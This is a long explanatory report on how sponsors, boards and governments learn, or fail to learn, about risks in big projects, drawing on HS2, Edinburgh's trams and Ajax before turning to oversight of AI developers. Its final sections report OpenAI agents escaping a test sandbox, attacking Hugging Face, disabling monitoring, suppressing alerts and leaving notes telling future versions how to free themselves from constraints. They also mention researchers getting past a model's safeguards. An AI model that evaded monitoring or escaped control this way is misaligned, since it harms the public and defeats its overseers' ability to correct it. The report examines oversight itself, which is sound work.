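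A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. The shareholders' complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, that internal safety complaints had no route to the directors, and that managers mentioned safety to the board only when they chose to. The judge allowed the case to proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Neither this case nor Blue Bell's went to trial, so the courts never established whether the allegations were true.

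Safety is as central to a company that builds powerful AI models as it is to one that builds aircraft. A board with no safety committee and no regular reports would be taking a legal risk, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both avoided. But the duty is mainly to have a system, and courts do not require a very good one. In the example, the committee meets on schedule and reads a report with a reassuring score. Its members would probably have met their legal duty even though the report left out the most important fact.

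In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that a company's officers also have a duty to watch for signs of trouble in their own areas and report them upwards. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a director who chairs a technology committee and keeps quiet about problems an audit found in an AI system. The rest of the board then approves a wider rollout on incomplete information, and shareholders might have good grounds for a challenge. The duty is hardest to enforce against someone who softens a warning to something like "the test has known limitations", because that person has still reported something.

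### Dangerous but lawful development

Blue Bell and Boeing worked under detailed safety laws, and most successful claims of this kind involve a company that broke the law. An AI company could release a model that helps someone build a weapon and still not have broken any law. Delaware's courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee ordinary business risks, because investors want companies to take risks and judges are poorly placed to second-guess those decisions.

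The closest precedent is probably a 2022 case about SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers had used its product to break into its customers' networks, including those of US government agencies. Shareholders sued, complaining that the committee responsible for cybersecurity had not reported to the full board on it for about two years. The judge called this subpar but dismissed the case, partly because SolarWinds had not broken any law on cybersecurity. The judge left open the possibility that a lawful risk could be serious enough to make directors liable. If a court treated AI the same way, directors who heard nothing about a dangerous but legal model would probably escape liability.

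New laws may narrow this gap. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If executives quietly skip a test that the company promised in its framework, the company may now be breaking the law, so its directors need a way to find out. But the law gives directors less reason to ask about dangers outside the framework, and it gives companies a reason to promise less.

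Even a broader duty would leave enforcement mostly to shareholders. They sue on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company. Someone harmed by an AI model could not bring such a case. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must also consider people affected by the business, but those people cannot sue to enforce this either. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, typically 2% of the company, can do so.

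OpenAI's undertakings are unusual because attorneys general can enforce them, without owning shares or showing that the company lost money. But to find out whether the Safety and Security Committee is being told enough, they have to rely on the committee itself or on OpenAI.

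## Why do project bodies come to defend projects to their sponsors?

When a government department wants a railway or a new armoured vehicle, it usually acts as the sponsor and leaves a project body to manage construction and report on progress. The department then has much the same problem as the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's safety committee, because most of what it knows comes from the organisation it oversees.

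British inquiries have examined three such projects in unusual detail: the High Speed 2 railway, Edinburgh's trams and the Army's Ajax vehicle. In each case, people close to the work had doubts that reached ministers or councillors late, in a weaker form or not at all.

### From builder to advocate

A project body usually becomes a defender of its project in five steps:

1. The sponsor hands over the work, and the expertise goes with it. The project body can pay engineers and contract managers what the market demands, and the department usually can't.
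2. The project body becomes the sponsor's main source of information. It produces the cost estimates, schedules and risk assessments, and few outsiders could redo them. In the extreme case it has an information monopoly, meaning that the sponsor can learn about the work only from the people doing it.
3. The project body comes to depend on the project. If a company exists to build one railway, cancelling the railway ends its budget, its staff's jobs and much of its managers' reputation.
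4. Outsiders criticise the project, and the sponsor asks the project body whether they are right. The people who know enough to reply are the people under criticism.
5. By then, ministers have publicly backed the project. A minister who asks a hard question may get an answer that would be embarrassing to publish, and so has a reason not to ask.

A project body can come to defend its project to sponsors without anyone lying. Individual managers already tend to write overly optimistic status reports, and in a single-project company their colleagues and superiors share the same interest, so few people have a reason to correct them.

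### HS2 Ltd and its board

High Speed 2 (HS2) began as a plan for a fast railway from London to Manchester and Leeds. In 2023 the government cancelled everything beyond the West Midlands. The sponsor is the Department for Transport, and the project body is HS2 Ltd, a company the government set up in 2009. *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review* (Stewart, 2025) examined how the department had overseen the company. *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (Lovegrove, 2026) then looked at what the civil service had done wrong.

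One advantage of using a company was that it could hire expensive specialists. The most senior civil servants earn about half as much as their private-sector equivalents, according to Lovegrove, so the department relied on consultants to examine much of what HS2 Ltd sent. HS2 Ltd supplied "the vast bulk of the information" that officials and ministers received.

Until the government approved the main construction work in 2020, no transport or Treasury official was a director of HS2 Ltd, although one attended board meetings as an observer. Interviewees told Lovegrove that the board, and especially the chair and top executives, had developed a "fortress mentality" and become "cheerleaders" for high-speed rail in general. Ministers decided whether Britain needed the railway, and HS2 Ltd's job was only to build it within the agreed cost or explain clearly why it couldn't.

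The directors had trouble seeing problems too. In 2019 one of them described the data in the board papers as "a veil behind which less good news becomes difficult to assess". Another review of the board two years later found the papers still unwieldy and inconsistent. The government worked from the same information, so problems obscured in the papers were also hard for ministers to see.

### What HS2 would cost

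Estimates of HS2's cost are hard to compare because they use prices from different years. The table covers the line between London and the West Midlands. The last column, taken from Lovegrove, shows the top of each range in 2019 prices.

| Year | Estimate | Price base | Top of range in 2019 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | £21.9 billion | 2011 prices | £26.8 billion |
| 2020 | £35–45 billion | 2019 prices | £44.6 billion |
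| 2023 | £45–54 billion (department); £49–57 billion (HS2 Ltd) | 2019 prices | £54 billion |
| 2024 | £54–66 billion (HS2 Ltd, interim) | 2019 prices | £66 billion |
| 2026 | £87.7–102.7 billion | Mixed | £82.2 billion |

The "mixed" base counts money already spent at the prices HS2 Ltd paid, and future costs at 2025 prices. According to the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026), the latest range is equivalent to £70.9–82.2 billion in 2019 prices. The cost has roughly tripled after allowing for inflation, though a direct comparison of £21.9 billion with £102.7 billion would suggest a nearly fivefold rise.

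Ministers used the 2020 budget to decide whether to start building. Officials began with an estimate of £35 billion. Using the record of comparable projects, they added £5 billion to reach £40 billion, which about half of such projects would stay within, and another £5 billion to reach £45 billion, which three quarters would. They then told HS2 Ltd to build the line for £40 billion, so by the department's own method it had only an even chance of meeting its target from the start.

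Stewart would have set the target at a level that 70% of projects meet and the full budget at one that 95% meet. A rough check supports this view. Stewart cites an average cost overrun of 39% for rail projects, and adding that to £35 billion gives about £49 billion, more than the whole £45 billion budget. A wish to present an "affordable cost" made the problem worse. The main construction contracts started from costs "driven down to what was perceived to be affordable", and the separate risk allowance also proved much too small.

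In January 2020, officials advised ministers that HS2's budget could absorb the cost increases seen in 70–75% of comparable projects. A minister could reasonably conclude that HS2 would go over budget only if it performed as badly as the worst quarter of those projects. Lovegrove thinks nobody could make such comparisons reliably while so much of the design was unfinished. The advice did warn that costs might rise further, but it gave little indication of how far.

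### Who answered the critics?

Before the decision, the government asked Douglas Oakervee, a former chair of HS2 Ltd, to lead a review of whether to continue. Almost all of the panel recommended building the full route. In a dissenting report published in January 2020, the vice chair, Lord Berkeley, doubted the cost, the schedule and HS2 Ltd's ability to manage the work.

Berkeley's estimates were much closer to today's cost than the ones ministers relied on. But Lovegrove found good reason to doubt Berkeley's method, and some of the later increases came from causes Berkeley hadn't identified. The panel had questioned Berkeley at length before rejecting his figures. Oakervee's report described his old company's weaknesses in detail, so he wasn't simply defending it.

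The official advice did more damage than the choice of reviewer. It relied heavily on Oakervee's work and focused on whether to go ahead. It didn't offer ministers the option of delaying construction while engineers finished the design or looked for a better form of contract. Ministers therefore had a dissenting report, but if they believed it, they had no worked-out alternative to act on.

### Why so many reviews changed so little

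The department did have its own team watching HS2 Ltd, called the Project Representative, which inspected the work and reported every month. It had the equivalent of six full-time staff, compared with four for Thames Tideway, a London sewer tunnel that cost less than any one of HS2's main construction contracts. The senior official in charge of HS2 was also responsible for other rail projects. Stewart heard that the department's staff too often responded to problems by asking for more and more information, when they needed the expertise to challenge what they already had.

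There were many other reviewers, but most looked at procedures. HS2 Ltd's internal checkers asked whether staff had followed the right process to produce an estimate, and rarely whether the estimate was plausible. An independent panel reviewed the main construction contracts eight times before HS2 Ltd awarded them and only once afterwards, when costs were rising. The government's internal auditors found some relevant issues but missed the main problems with cost and schedule.

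Reviewers also softened their conclusions. The independent panel nearly always gave one of its two middle ratings, "reasonable" or "moderate", and put its real concerns in the conditions it attached. Some required a director to fix a problem before approval. Stewart could not establish whether decision-makers gave the conditions enough weight. Recommendations from the Project Representative piled up because neither the department nor HS2 Ltd took responsibility for them.

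More reviews made this worse. At least four other reviews overlapped with Stewart's, and HS2 Ltd's leaders spent much of their time responding to them. One set of contracts passed through eight levels of approval. The National Audit Office found that the approval process could take nine months and led to few significant changes. With so many reviewers, each could also assume that another had checked the figures.

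A department had few moderate ways to respond, even if it believed the critics. It could take over parts of the work or remove the chair or chief executive, but officials were reluctant to go that far. Lovegrove thinks they should have more seriously considered changing the leadership. Politicians wanted to keep the project moving, and replacing executives would have slowed it down.

### When the sponsor rejected the bad news

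From 2022, HS2 Ltd itself warned the department about costs. That autumn it formally told the department that it could not build the line for the target cost. A year later it said the cost would probably exceed the whole budget. In November 2023 its estimate was higher than the one the department would accept. It produced a still higher range in 2024, and the department called the figures unreliable. The 2026 estimate is well above all of these.

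This case shows that a project body doesn't always play down the cost. Its incentives probably change once construction begins. Before approval, a high estimate can stop the project. Afterwards, running out of money may be the greater danger, which gives the project body a reason to report high costs, while ministers who have announced a budget have a reason to resist them. The department also feared that HS2 Ltd would spend any extra money without trying to save it. After years of estimates that were too low, officials had no good way to tell whether a high one was honest.

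HS2 Ltd still had reason to fear giving bad news. The government cancelled the northern sections of the railway in October 2023, the same autumn as the company's second warning. Stewart thinks the continual threat of cancellation discouraged people from being open about problems.

HS2 Ltd's figures also affect the case for finishing the line. In May 2026 the department estimated that each pound spent on completion would produce between £1.50 and £6.40 of benefits. Had it known the present cost in 2020, the figure would have been 30 to 40 pence. The estimate improved partly because, under Treasury rules, money already spent no longer counts. But it also depends on the cost of cancelling the project, which the department subtracts from the cost of finishing it:

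benefits ÷ (cost of finishing − cost of cancelling)

Suppose, to use invented figures, that finishing the line would cost £45 billion and bring £30 billion of benefits. If cancelling would cost £10 billion, finishing costs £35 billion more than cancelling. The ratio of benefits to that extra cost is 30 ÷ 35, or about 0.9, so finishing is poor value. If cancelling would cost £40 billion, the extra cost is £5 billion and the ratio is 30 ÷ 5, or 6, so finishing looks excellent.

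The estimate of the cancellation cost came from HS2 Ltd, which would have no railway to build if the project were cancelled. The estimate has more than quadrupled since 2023, and the National Audit Office says no project of this size provides a benchmark for it. Part of the increase is reasonable, because HS2 Ltd has built more that would have to be made safe. The auditors do not accuse HS2 Ltd of inflating the figure, and the department said it decided to continue because the ratio was above 1.5. But anyone outside the company would struggle to show that the figure was wrong.

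Stewart and Lovegrove seem to disagree about enthusiasm for HS2. Lovegrove criticises the company's "cheerleaders", whereas Stewart wants everyone involved to speak up for the project more, because constant criticism drives away good staff. A minister could praise the railway in public without affecting what anyone reports. Enthusiasm is riskier when the people who prepare the estimates also see it as their job to keep the project popular.

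### Edinburgh's trams

Neither review of HS2 found that anyone had deliberately falsified the figures. The evidence of deceit is much stronger for Edinburgh's tram line. Lord Hardie, a former judge who led the public inquiry into the line, set out the main facts in the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 25*.

The City of Edinburgh Council owned tie, a company that managed its transport projects. By late 2007 the trams were the only project tie had left. The council budgeted £545 million, £500 million of it from the Scottish government, for a line from the airport to Newhaven that would open in summer 2011. The line opened in May 2014 and reached only the city centre. The council put the cost at £776.7 million. Hardie added items the council had left out and got about £836 million. He expected the full line to Newhaven to cost over £1 billion.

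tie had started with a sensible plan. It would finish the design and move the pipes and cables under the streets before signing the main contract, so that the builders could offer a firm price. By December 2007 it had done neither. Waiting would have been safer, but tie feared that a delay would cost it the government grant. Nobody asked the Scottish government whether this was true, and it turned out not to be. When tie signed the contract in May 2008, both sides knew that some of the assumptions behind the price were false and that the price would therefore rise. Hardie called tie's conduct "reckless".

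As the price rose during the final negotiations, tie cut the allowance for risk without good grounds, so the total appeared not to change. In one case, a tie employee acting on instructions changed a figure by hand to cut the allowance for delays by £1.3 million, a small sum. He told four senior colleagues that he had "pockled the spreadsheet" (fiddled it) and wrote of the council's officials, "I doubt they will notice what I have done." None of the four replied, which Hardie took as approval.

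Some of the council's own officials did ask questions, and recommended that outside consultants examine the risks. The council identified a firm, but tie objected strongly, and the council's directors agreed to a short review by a government office instead. The council's chief executive regarded the council and tie as "one family", which made it hard to consider that their interests might differ. After awkward meetings, tie's managers asked the directors to discourage officials from pursuing their questions. The directors did so, and asked one official not to attend future meetings.

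The Scottish government also sponsored the project and had its own experts, so tie was not at first its only source of information. In 2007, a new government that had promised to cancel the trams took office. It asked the Auditor General for a report before parliament debated the project. A tie manager withheld two slides showing that the design was late from the auditors' briefing. Parliament voted to continue the project. Ministers kept funding it but withdrew most of their experts' oversight and removed the points at which they could have reviewed the project before releasing more money.

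Hardie found no acceptable explanation for this. Unlike the ministers in the usual pattern, these ministers had opposed the project, but they also stopped asking questions. A sponsor may avoid bad news because it has backed a project or because it wants no further involvement.

Councillors were supposed to make the big decisions but knew least. On 1 May 2008 a report to them stated that 95% of the main costs were "fixed" and that work on the pipes and cables was on time and within budget. Both statements were false. In 2010, officials told councillors that legal disputes with the builders were "finely balanced", although tie had lost most of them on the legal principles. The council's officials were now defending the project to councillors, as tie had done to the officials.

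An estimate of the cost of stopping also played a part. In 2011 the council compared the cost of finishing the line with the same builders to the cost of ending the contract and hiring new ones. Ending the contract looked substantially cheaper until the eve of the settlement talks. Its estimated cost then rose by £150 million, which made keeping the builders, the council's preferred option, cheaper. Hardie saw no detailed support for the increase and found it hard to avoid inferring that somebody had added it to justify the settlement.

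### Should misleading a sponsor be a crime?

Edinburgh's council had no effective remedy against tie because it owned and funded the company, so any damages would have come out of its own money. Hardie recommended that Scottish ministers consider making individuals, as well as companies, pay damages if they knowingly give council officials or councillors false information or leave out relevant facts. Officials who mislead councillors would also be liable. A personal penalty might well have deterred the man with the spreadsheet, or led one of his four colleagues to object.

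He also asked ministers to consider a criminal offence with strict liability, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. This is riskier, because every report leaves out some facts, and an official who could be prosecuted for an honest omission might put everything into a 400-page report. That could make bad news harder to find, and HS2's directors already had trouble finding it in their papers.

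A third proposal may be the most useful. Hardie suggested a legal duty to volunteer relevant facts to auditors, like the duty insurance buyers owe their insurers. Auditors who don't know that a design is late may never ask about it. Hardie could not determine whether tie had misled the auditors about delays or just not mentioned them, because the auditors had destroyed their records after six years.

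### Ajax: a safety warning that arrived late

A safety problem can stay hidden until it hurts someone, whereas the cost of a railway eventually becomes clear because somebody has to pay the bills. Ajax is a family of armoured vehicles that General Dynamics builds for the British Army, which ordered 589 of them in 2014 and hoped to field them by 2017. During trials, soldiers complained about noise and vibration. In a statement carried by Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 16th December 2021* (2021), a minister told MPs that the levels had been above the legal limit and might have contributed to hearing loss in a small number of people.

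The Ministry of Defence's procurement agency issued a safety notice in 2018, but nobody then set up a single system for reporting noise and vibration, according to Overt Defense's *“Complex Combination” Of Institutional Weaknesses Allowed Ajax-Related Hearing Injuries* (2021), which summarises an official health and safety review. The Army's trials unit reported incidents in batches, which the reviewers called "ineffectual". The manufacturer's crews said they had noticed no such problems. Officials therefore had two conflicting accounts and could treat the danger as still under discussion.

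Clive Sheldon, a senior lawyer, reported in 2023 on how the ministry had handled the warnings. He found a "reticence" to pass concerns upwards, and said it took a long time before anyone stepped back and asked what was going on. The BBC's *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review* quotes his finding that ministers and senior staff were surprised to learn, in late 2020 and early 2021, how much trouble the programme was in. The safety notice had come roughly two years earlier.

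The soldiers who felt the vibration were employed by the same ministry that was paying for the vehicles, so the sponsor had its own source of information. But their complaints had to pass through an army that wanted the vehicle and an agency responsible for delivering it. Even a sponsor with excellent sources can learn little from them if the people in between want the project to succeed.

The ministry accepted 15 of Sheldon's 24 recommendations outright and the other nine in principle. By November 2023 it had created new routes for officials to raise safety concerns, according to *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review* (Markson, 2023).

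Much the same thing happened two years later. In November 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard declared Ajax ready for initial operations. About three weeks later, soldiers fell ill during an exercise on Salisbury Plain, some of them vomiting or shaking, according to The Week's *Why ‘troubled’ Ajax tanks are making a comeback*. Ward's *Army blames soldiers’ ‘user error’ after Ajax crews left vomiting and shaking* reports that 35 soldiers across 23 vehicles were affected. The ministry later removed the official responsible for the programme, according to Civil Service World's *‘Angry is an understatement’*.

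The Army then investigated its own vehicle. It found technical faults such as loose bolts and wrongly tensioned tracks but no single cause, and a general told MPs that crews had not operated and maintained the vehicles to specification. Officials added that soldiers should carry out maintenance checks every time they stopped. According to Dartford, in *MPs question if Army’s £6.3 billion Ajax armoured vehicle will ever be*, the chair of the parliamentary committee that heard this called it "an insult to intelligence". The explanation may be technically accurate, but it shifts the fault from the vehicle to its users, and the Army had just declared the vehicle ready.

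In November 2026, a further review by Jonathan Simcock, former head of the government's projects authority, found that the Ajax vehicle had been nowhere near ready. LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* quotes his conclusion that "concerns raised by staff were often disregarded". Sheldon had mainly described people who were slow to speak up in 2023, but Simcock described leaders ignoring those who did, a problem that new reporting routes alone cannot solve.

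### Lies, optimism, changing demands or weak sponsors?

The best-known explanation for bad estimates is strategic misrepresentation, in which people deliberately understate costs to get a project approved. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, argued for it with two colleagues in 2002. They found that about nine in ten of 258 transport projects had cost more than forecast, with no improvement over 70 years. They reasoned that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink with experience.

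But some honest mistakes mostly go one way. People tend to underestimate how long their own plans will take and what they will cost, even when they know that similar plans went badly. This optimism bias would produce the same statistics as lying. The way governments choose projects would too. Suppose ten possible railways would each cost £10 billion, and honest estimates for them fall at random between £8 billion and £12 billion. If a government picks the railway with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about £8.4 billion on average, and the project will then overrun by about 20%.

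The choice among projects can explain why a first estimate is too low, but not why HS2's estimates kept rising. Lovegrove lists six published estimates from 2012 to 2026, each higher than the last. If each revision were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of five rises in a row would be about 3%. Something kept the estimates too low throughout, although we cannot tell from the figures whether it was dishonesty or optimism.

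Documents and testimony are better evidence of intent. The spreadsheet email and the missing slides show deliberate deception in Edinburgh. For Ajax, Sheldon wrote that "optimism bias infected some of the thinking" of senior people, and a minister said he had found no evidence of misconduct, according to Forces News. HS2 falls between deliberate deception and optimism bias. Stewart describes pressure to make costs look affordable, which can lead people to choose the most hopeful assumption each time without writing down a figure they know to be false.

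The difference between lying and being sincerely wrong matters most when choosing a remedy. Penalties may deter someone tempted to lie about a schedule, but they will do little to change the mind of someone who believes it. Project bodies also tend to recruit people who already believe in the project. Of the people who joined HS2 Ltd in 2024, 60% said they joined because the project inspired them.

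Nuno Gil and Jeffrey Pinto, who have studied the planning of large British projects, argue that a budget can become outdated even if a project's promoters are neither lying nor optimistic. Many independent parties can block or change a big project, so its promoters make concessions to win them over, and the original budget no longer fits what they are building. This happened to some extent in all three cases. HS2 needed more than 8,000 planning and environmental consents, and changes for people who petitioned parliament cost around £1.2 billion instead of the expected £245 million. Departments of Edinburgh's council sent separate, late comments on the tram's design. The Army's vehicle acquired 1,318 extra requirements, according to The Week.

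Changing demands explain why a project costs more than planned, but not why its sponsor is the last to find out. A project body with nothing to hide could report each concession, and how much it added to the cost, at the time.

Weak sponsors explain that better, and they appear in all three cases. The transport department couldn't match HS2 Ltd's expertise. Edinburgh's directors silenced their own officials. The 2021 review of Ajax found that the Army and procurement staff working on it lacked the necessary experience and knowledge. A weak sponsor lets lies and excessive optimism go uncorrected, even though it doesn't cause them. On Thames Tideway, which had private investors with money at risk, the board and executives spent three days going through the cost estimate before building it into the contracts. Stewart found that nobody could have done the same under HS2's arrangements.

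This evidence is limited because governments order inquiries into projects that go wrong. Nobody has searched the files of successful projects for altered spreadsheets or overoptimistic board papers. If many successful projects also had weak sponsors, weak sponsorship would explain less than it seems to. Investigators also know how the project turned out, which makes the right warning easy to pick out. To act on Lord Berkeley's warning in 2020, a minister would have had to believe him over a panel that had examined his figures and found them unconvincing.

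Comparisons with other projects help only a little. Stewart suggests that having several sponsors or outside investors protects a project. But Crossrail, a railway under London, opened more than three years late even though it had two sponsors and an inspection team almost as large as HS2's for a project about a fifth of the size.

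## What do governments learn about AI development, and from whom?

The Department for Transport owned HS2 Ltd, so it could at least ask the company for any document it wanted. No government owns OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and officials mostly deal with them as regulators or as customers buying access to models. A government could also become a sponsor by commissioning a leading model of its own.

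| Role | What the company must tell officials | What it can choose to tell them | What they can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whatever a law lists, such as serious incidents | Test results, and early access to models | Models they can test, and documents they can subpoena |
| Customer | Whatever the contract specifies | Known weaknesses and future plans | How well the model does the customer's own work |
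| Sponsor | Potentially everything, if the funding agreement says so | Doubts that nobody thought to ask about | Almost anything, given enough expert staff |

A government learns little about how a model was made by buying it. The US Defense Department can see how a model handles military work, but not what it did during training. A dispute may also make a supplier more guarded, including with other departments. In March 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two are now in court. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

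### Early access and export controls

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for examining powerful models early. Under the framework, a developer may ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Officials set the threshold for that category through a classified process that measures how well models can hack, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. The order disclaims any licensing requirement and, as Just Security notes, cites no statute that would support one, so on paper a company can decline to take part.

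The White House has kept the framework secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepted that reviewing models before release is reasonable but objected that officials had published no criteria or timelines. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still didn't know in mid-October which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Any limit on sharing would matter a good deal to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models by agreement.

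Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took a much harder line with Anthropic, using export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes the unpublished letter that imposed the ban. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 became available again 19 days later.

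The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Although Commerce already had its testing agreement, the finding that prompted the government to act seems to have come from another company, after the release.

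Export controls can stop a model, but officials don't learn from them what is happening inside the company. The Commerce Department got some promises of information in exchange for lifting the controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. As the Atlantic Council notes, the two sides negotiated the agreement in private, so other companies can't tell whether the government expects the same of them.

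On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners after the government requested it, without a formal order. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the president, treats this as proof that the framework is voluntary in name only.

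The dates also show that a review before release may reveal little. By 8 July, agents in OpenAI's hacking tests were back on the internet and had rebuilt their message board. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that then attacked Hugging Face. No published account records whether officials knew about the trouble in the tests when they approved the launch. They would probably not have learned of it by examining the model alone, because the danger came from many agents working together.

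### What government testers can find

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute test models themselves. Both have voluntary agreements with leading developers, and they find faults. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered how an attacker could take control of computers that the company's ChatGPT Agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

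For the strongest American models, the testers depend on what developers give them. They can test open-weight models more freely because anyone can download them. CAISI has tested several Chinese open-weight models without needing the developers' help. According to the National Law Review, in July 2026 it judged one of them, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier.

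In the example of the single-attempt test, a government tester with access to the model could allow ten attempts and find the problem even if nobody at the company mentioned it. This is an advantage over a board that reads only the company's report. But the tester could not have found OpenAI's message board, which wasn't part of any model.

Some companies also promise to warn governments of danger, usually in cautious terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind as saying that it aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities if it assesses that a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This depends on the company's own assessment, so a doubt that doesn't reach its leaders won't reach the government either.

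### California's reporting law

California has made some reports compulsory. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The main deadlines are:

- **15 days** after discovering a critical safety incident, to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
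- **24 hours**, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to tell an appropriate authority such as the police.
- **Every three months**, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets, for large developers to send the office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

Large developers must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

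Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: someone gets hurt after a model is stolen or tampered with, someone gets hurt after a developer loses control of a model, or a catastrophic risk materializes. Late amendments narrowed the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

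KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face. That is probably right, since nobody is known to have been hurt, but the fourth kind of reportable incident might apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking. A lawyer could argue that escaping the test was something else, but would still have to show deception and the higher risk.

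*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries, defines an incident more broadly, as an event that did or could have caused harm. Under a rule with that definition, OpenAI might have had to report the unauthorised internet access its staff saw in late May, weeks before the attack. The state would also receive many more reports and need people who could tell which ones mattered.

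The evaluator's doubt about the single-attempt test would not count as an incident under SB 53. The company would publish a summary containing the reassuring score. The law bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. Executives could more easily use that defence if they had never heard the doubt. The law therefore gives a company some reason to keep such doubts from its executives, although it also protects staff who report certain dangers to the attorney general.

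The California Legislature exempted incident reports filed under SB 53 from public records requests. The first anonymized annual summary is due in January 2027. Legislators may see individual reports, sometimes with trade secrets redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company's tests.

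### What California learned about OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance. No court has ruled on the allegations.

At first, state officials relied on what OpenAI had announced and what reporters had found. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states wrote to the company demanding transparency about the attack (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). One of the letter's most alarming points, that an agent had left notes telling future versions how to free themselves from OpenAI's constraints, came from a Reuters report, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*.

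California opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The week before, OpenAI had volunteered that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Attorney General Bonta's office also asked the public for information in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

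The state says the subpoena produced little. Its complaint describes the response as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which takes the passage from CyberScoop. The state instead drew heavily on OpenAI's publications. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions one from October, in which OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

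According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. But the state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about these incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), so California does not know how serious most of them were.

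Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the 80 are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. "Loss of control" might describe both an agent that ignored an instruction inside a sealed test and one that broke into a hospital. A prosecutor has reason to make a warning sound worse, whereas managers tend to soften it as they pass it on.

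OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had identified no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to an agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. Pusateri also said the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and notified the organisations affected. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can brief officials many times without answering their hardest questions.

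The fines alone would have little effect on OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a judge could order the company to change how it tests models.

The lawsuit may be most valuable for the information it produces. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery, which requires each side to hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Musk's lawsuit did this for OpenAI's old board, though more than three years after ChatGPT launched. If the two sides settle early, the documents may stay private. Other companies may conclude from the case that a number they give a regulator can end up in a complaint against them.

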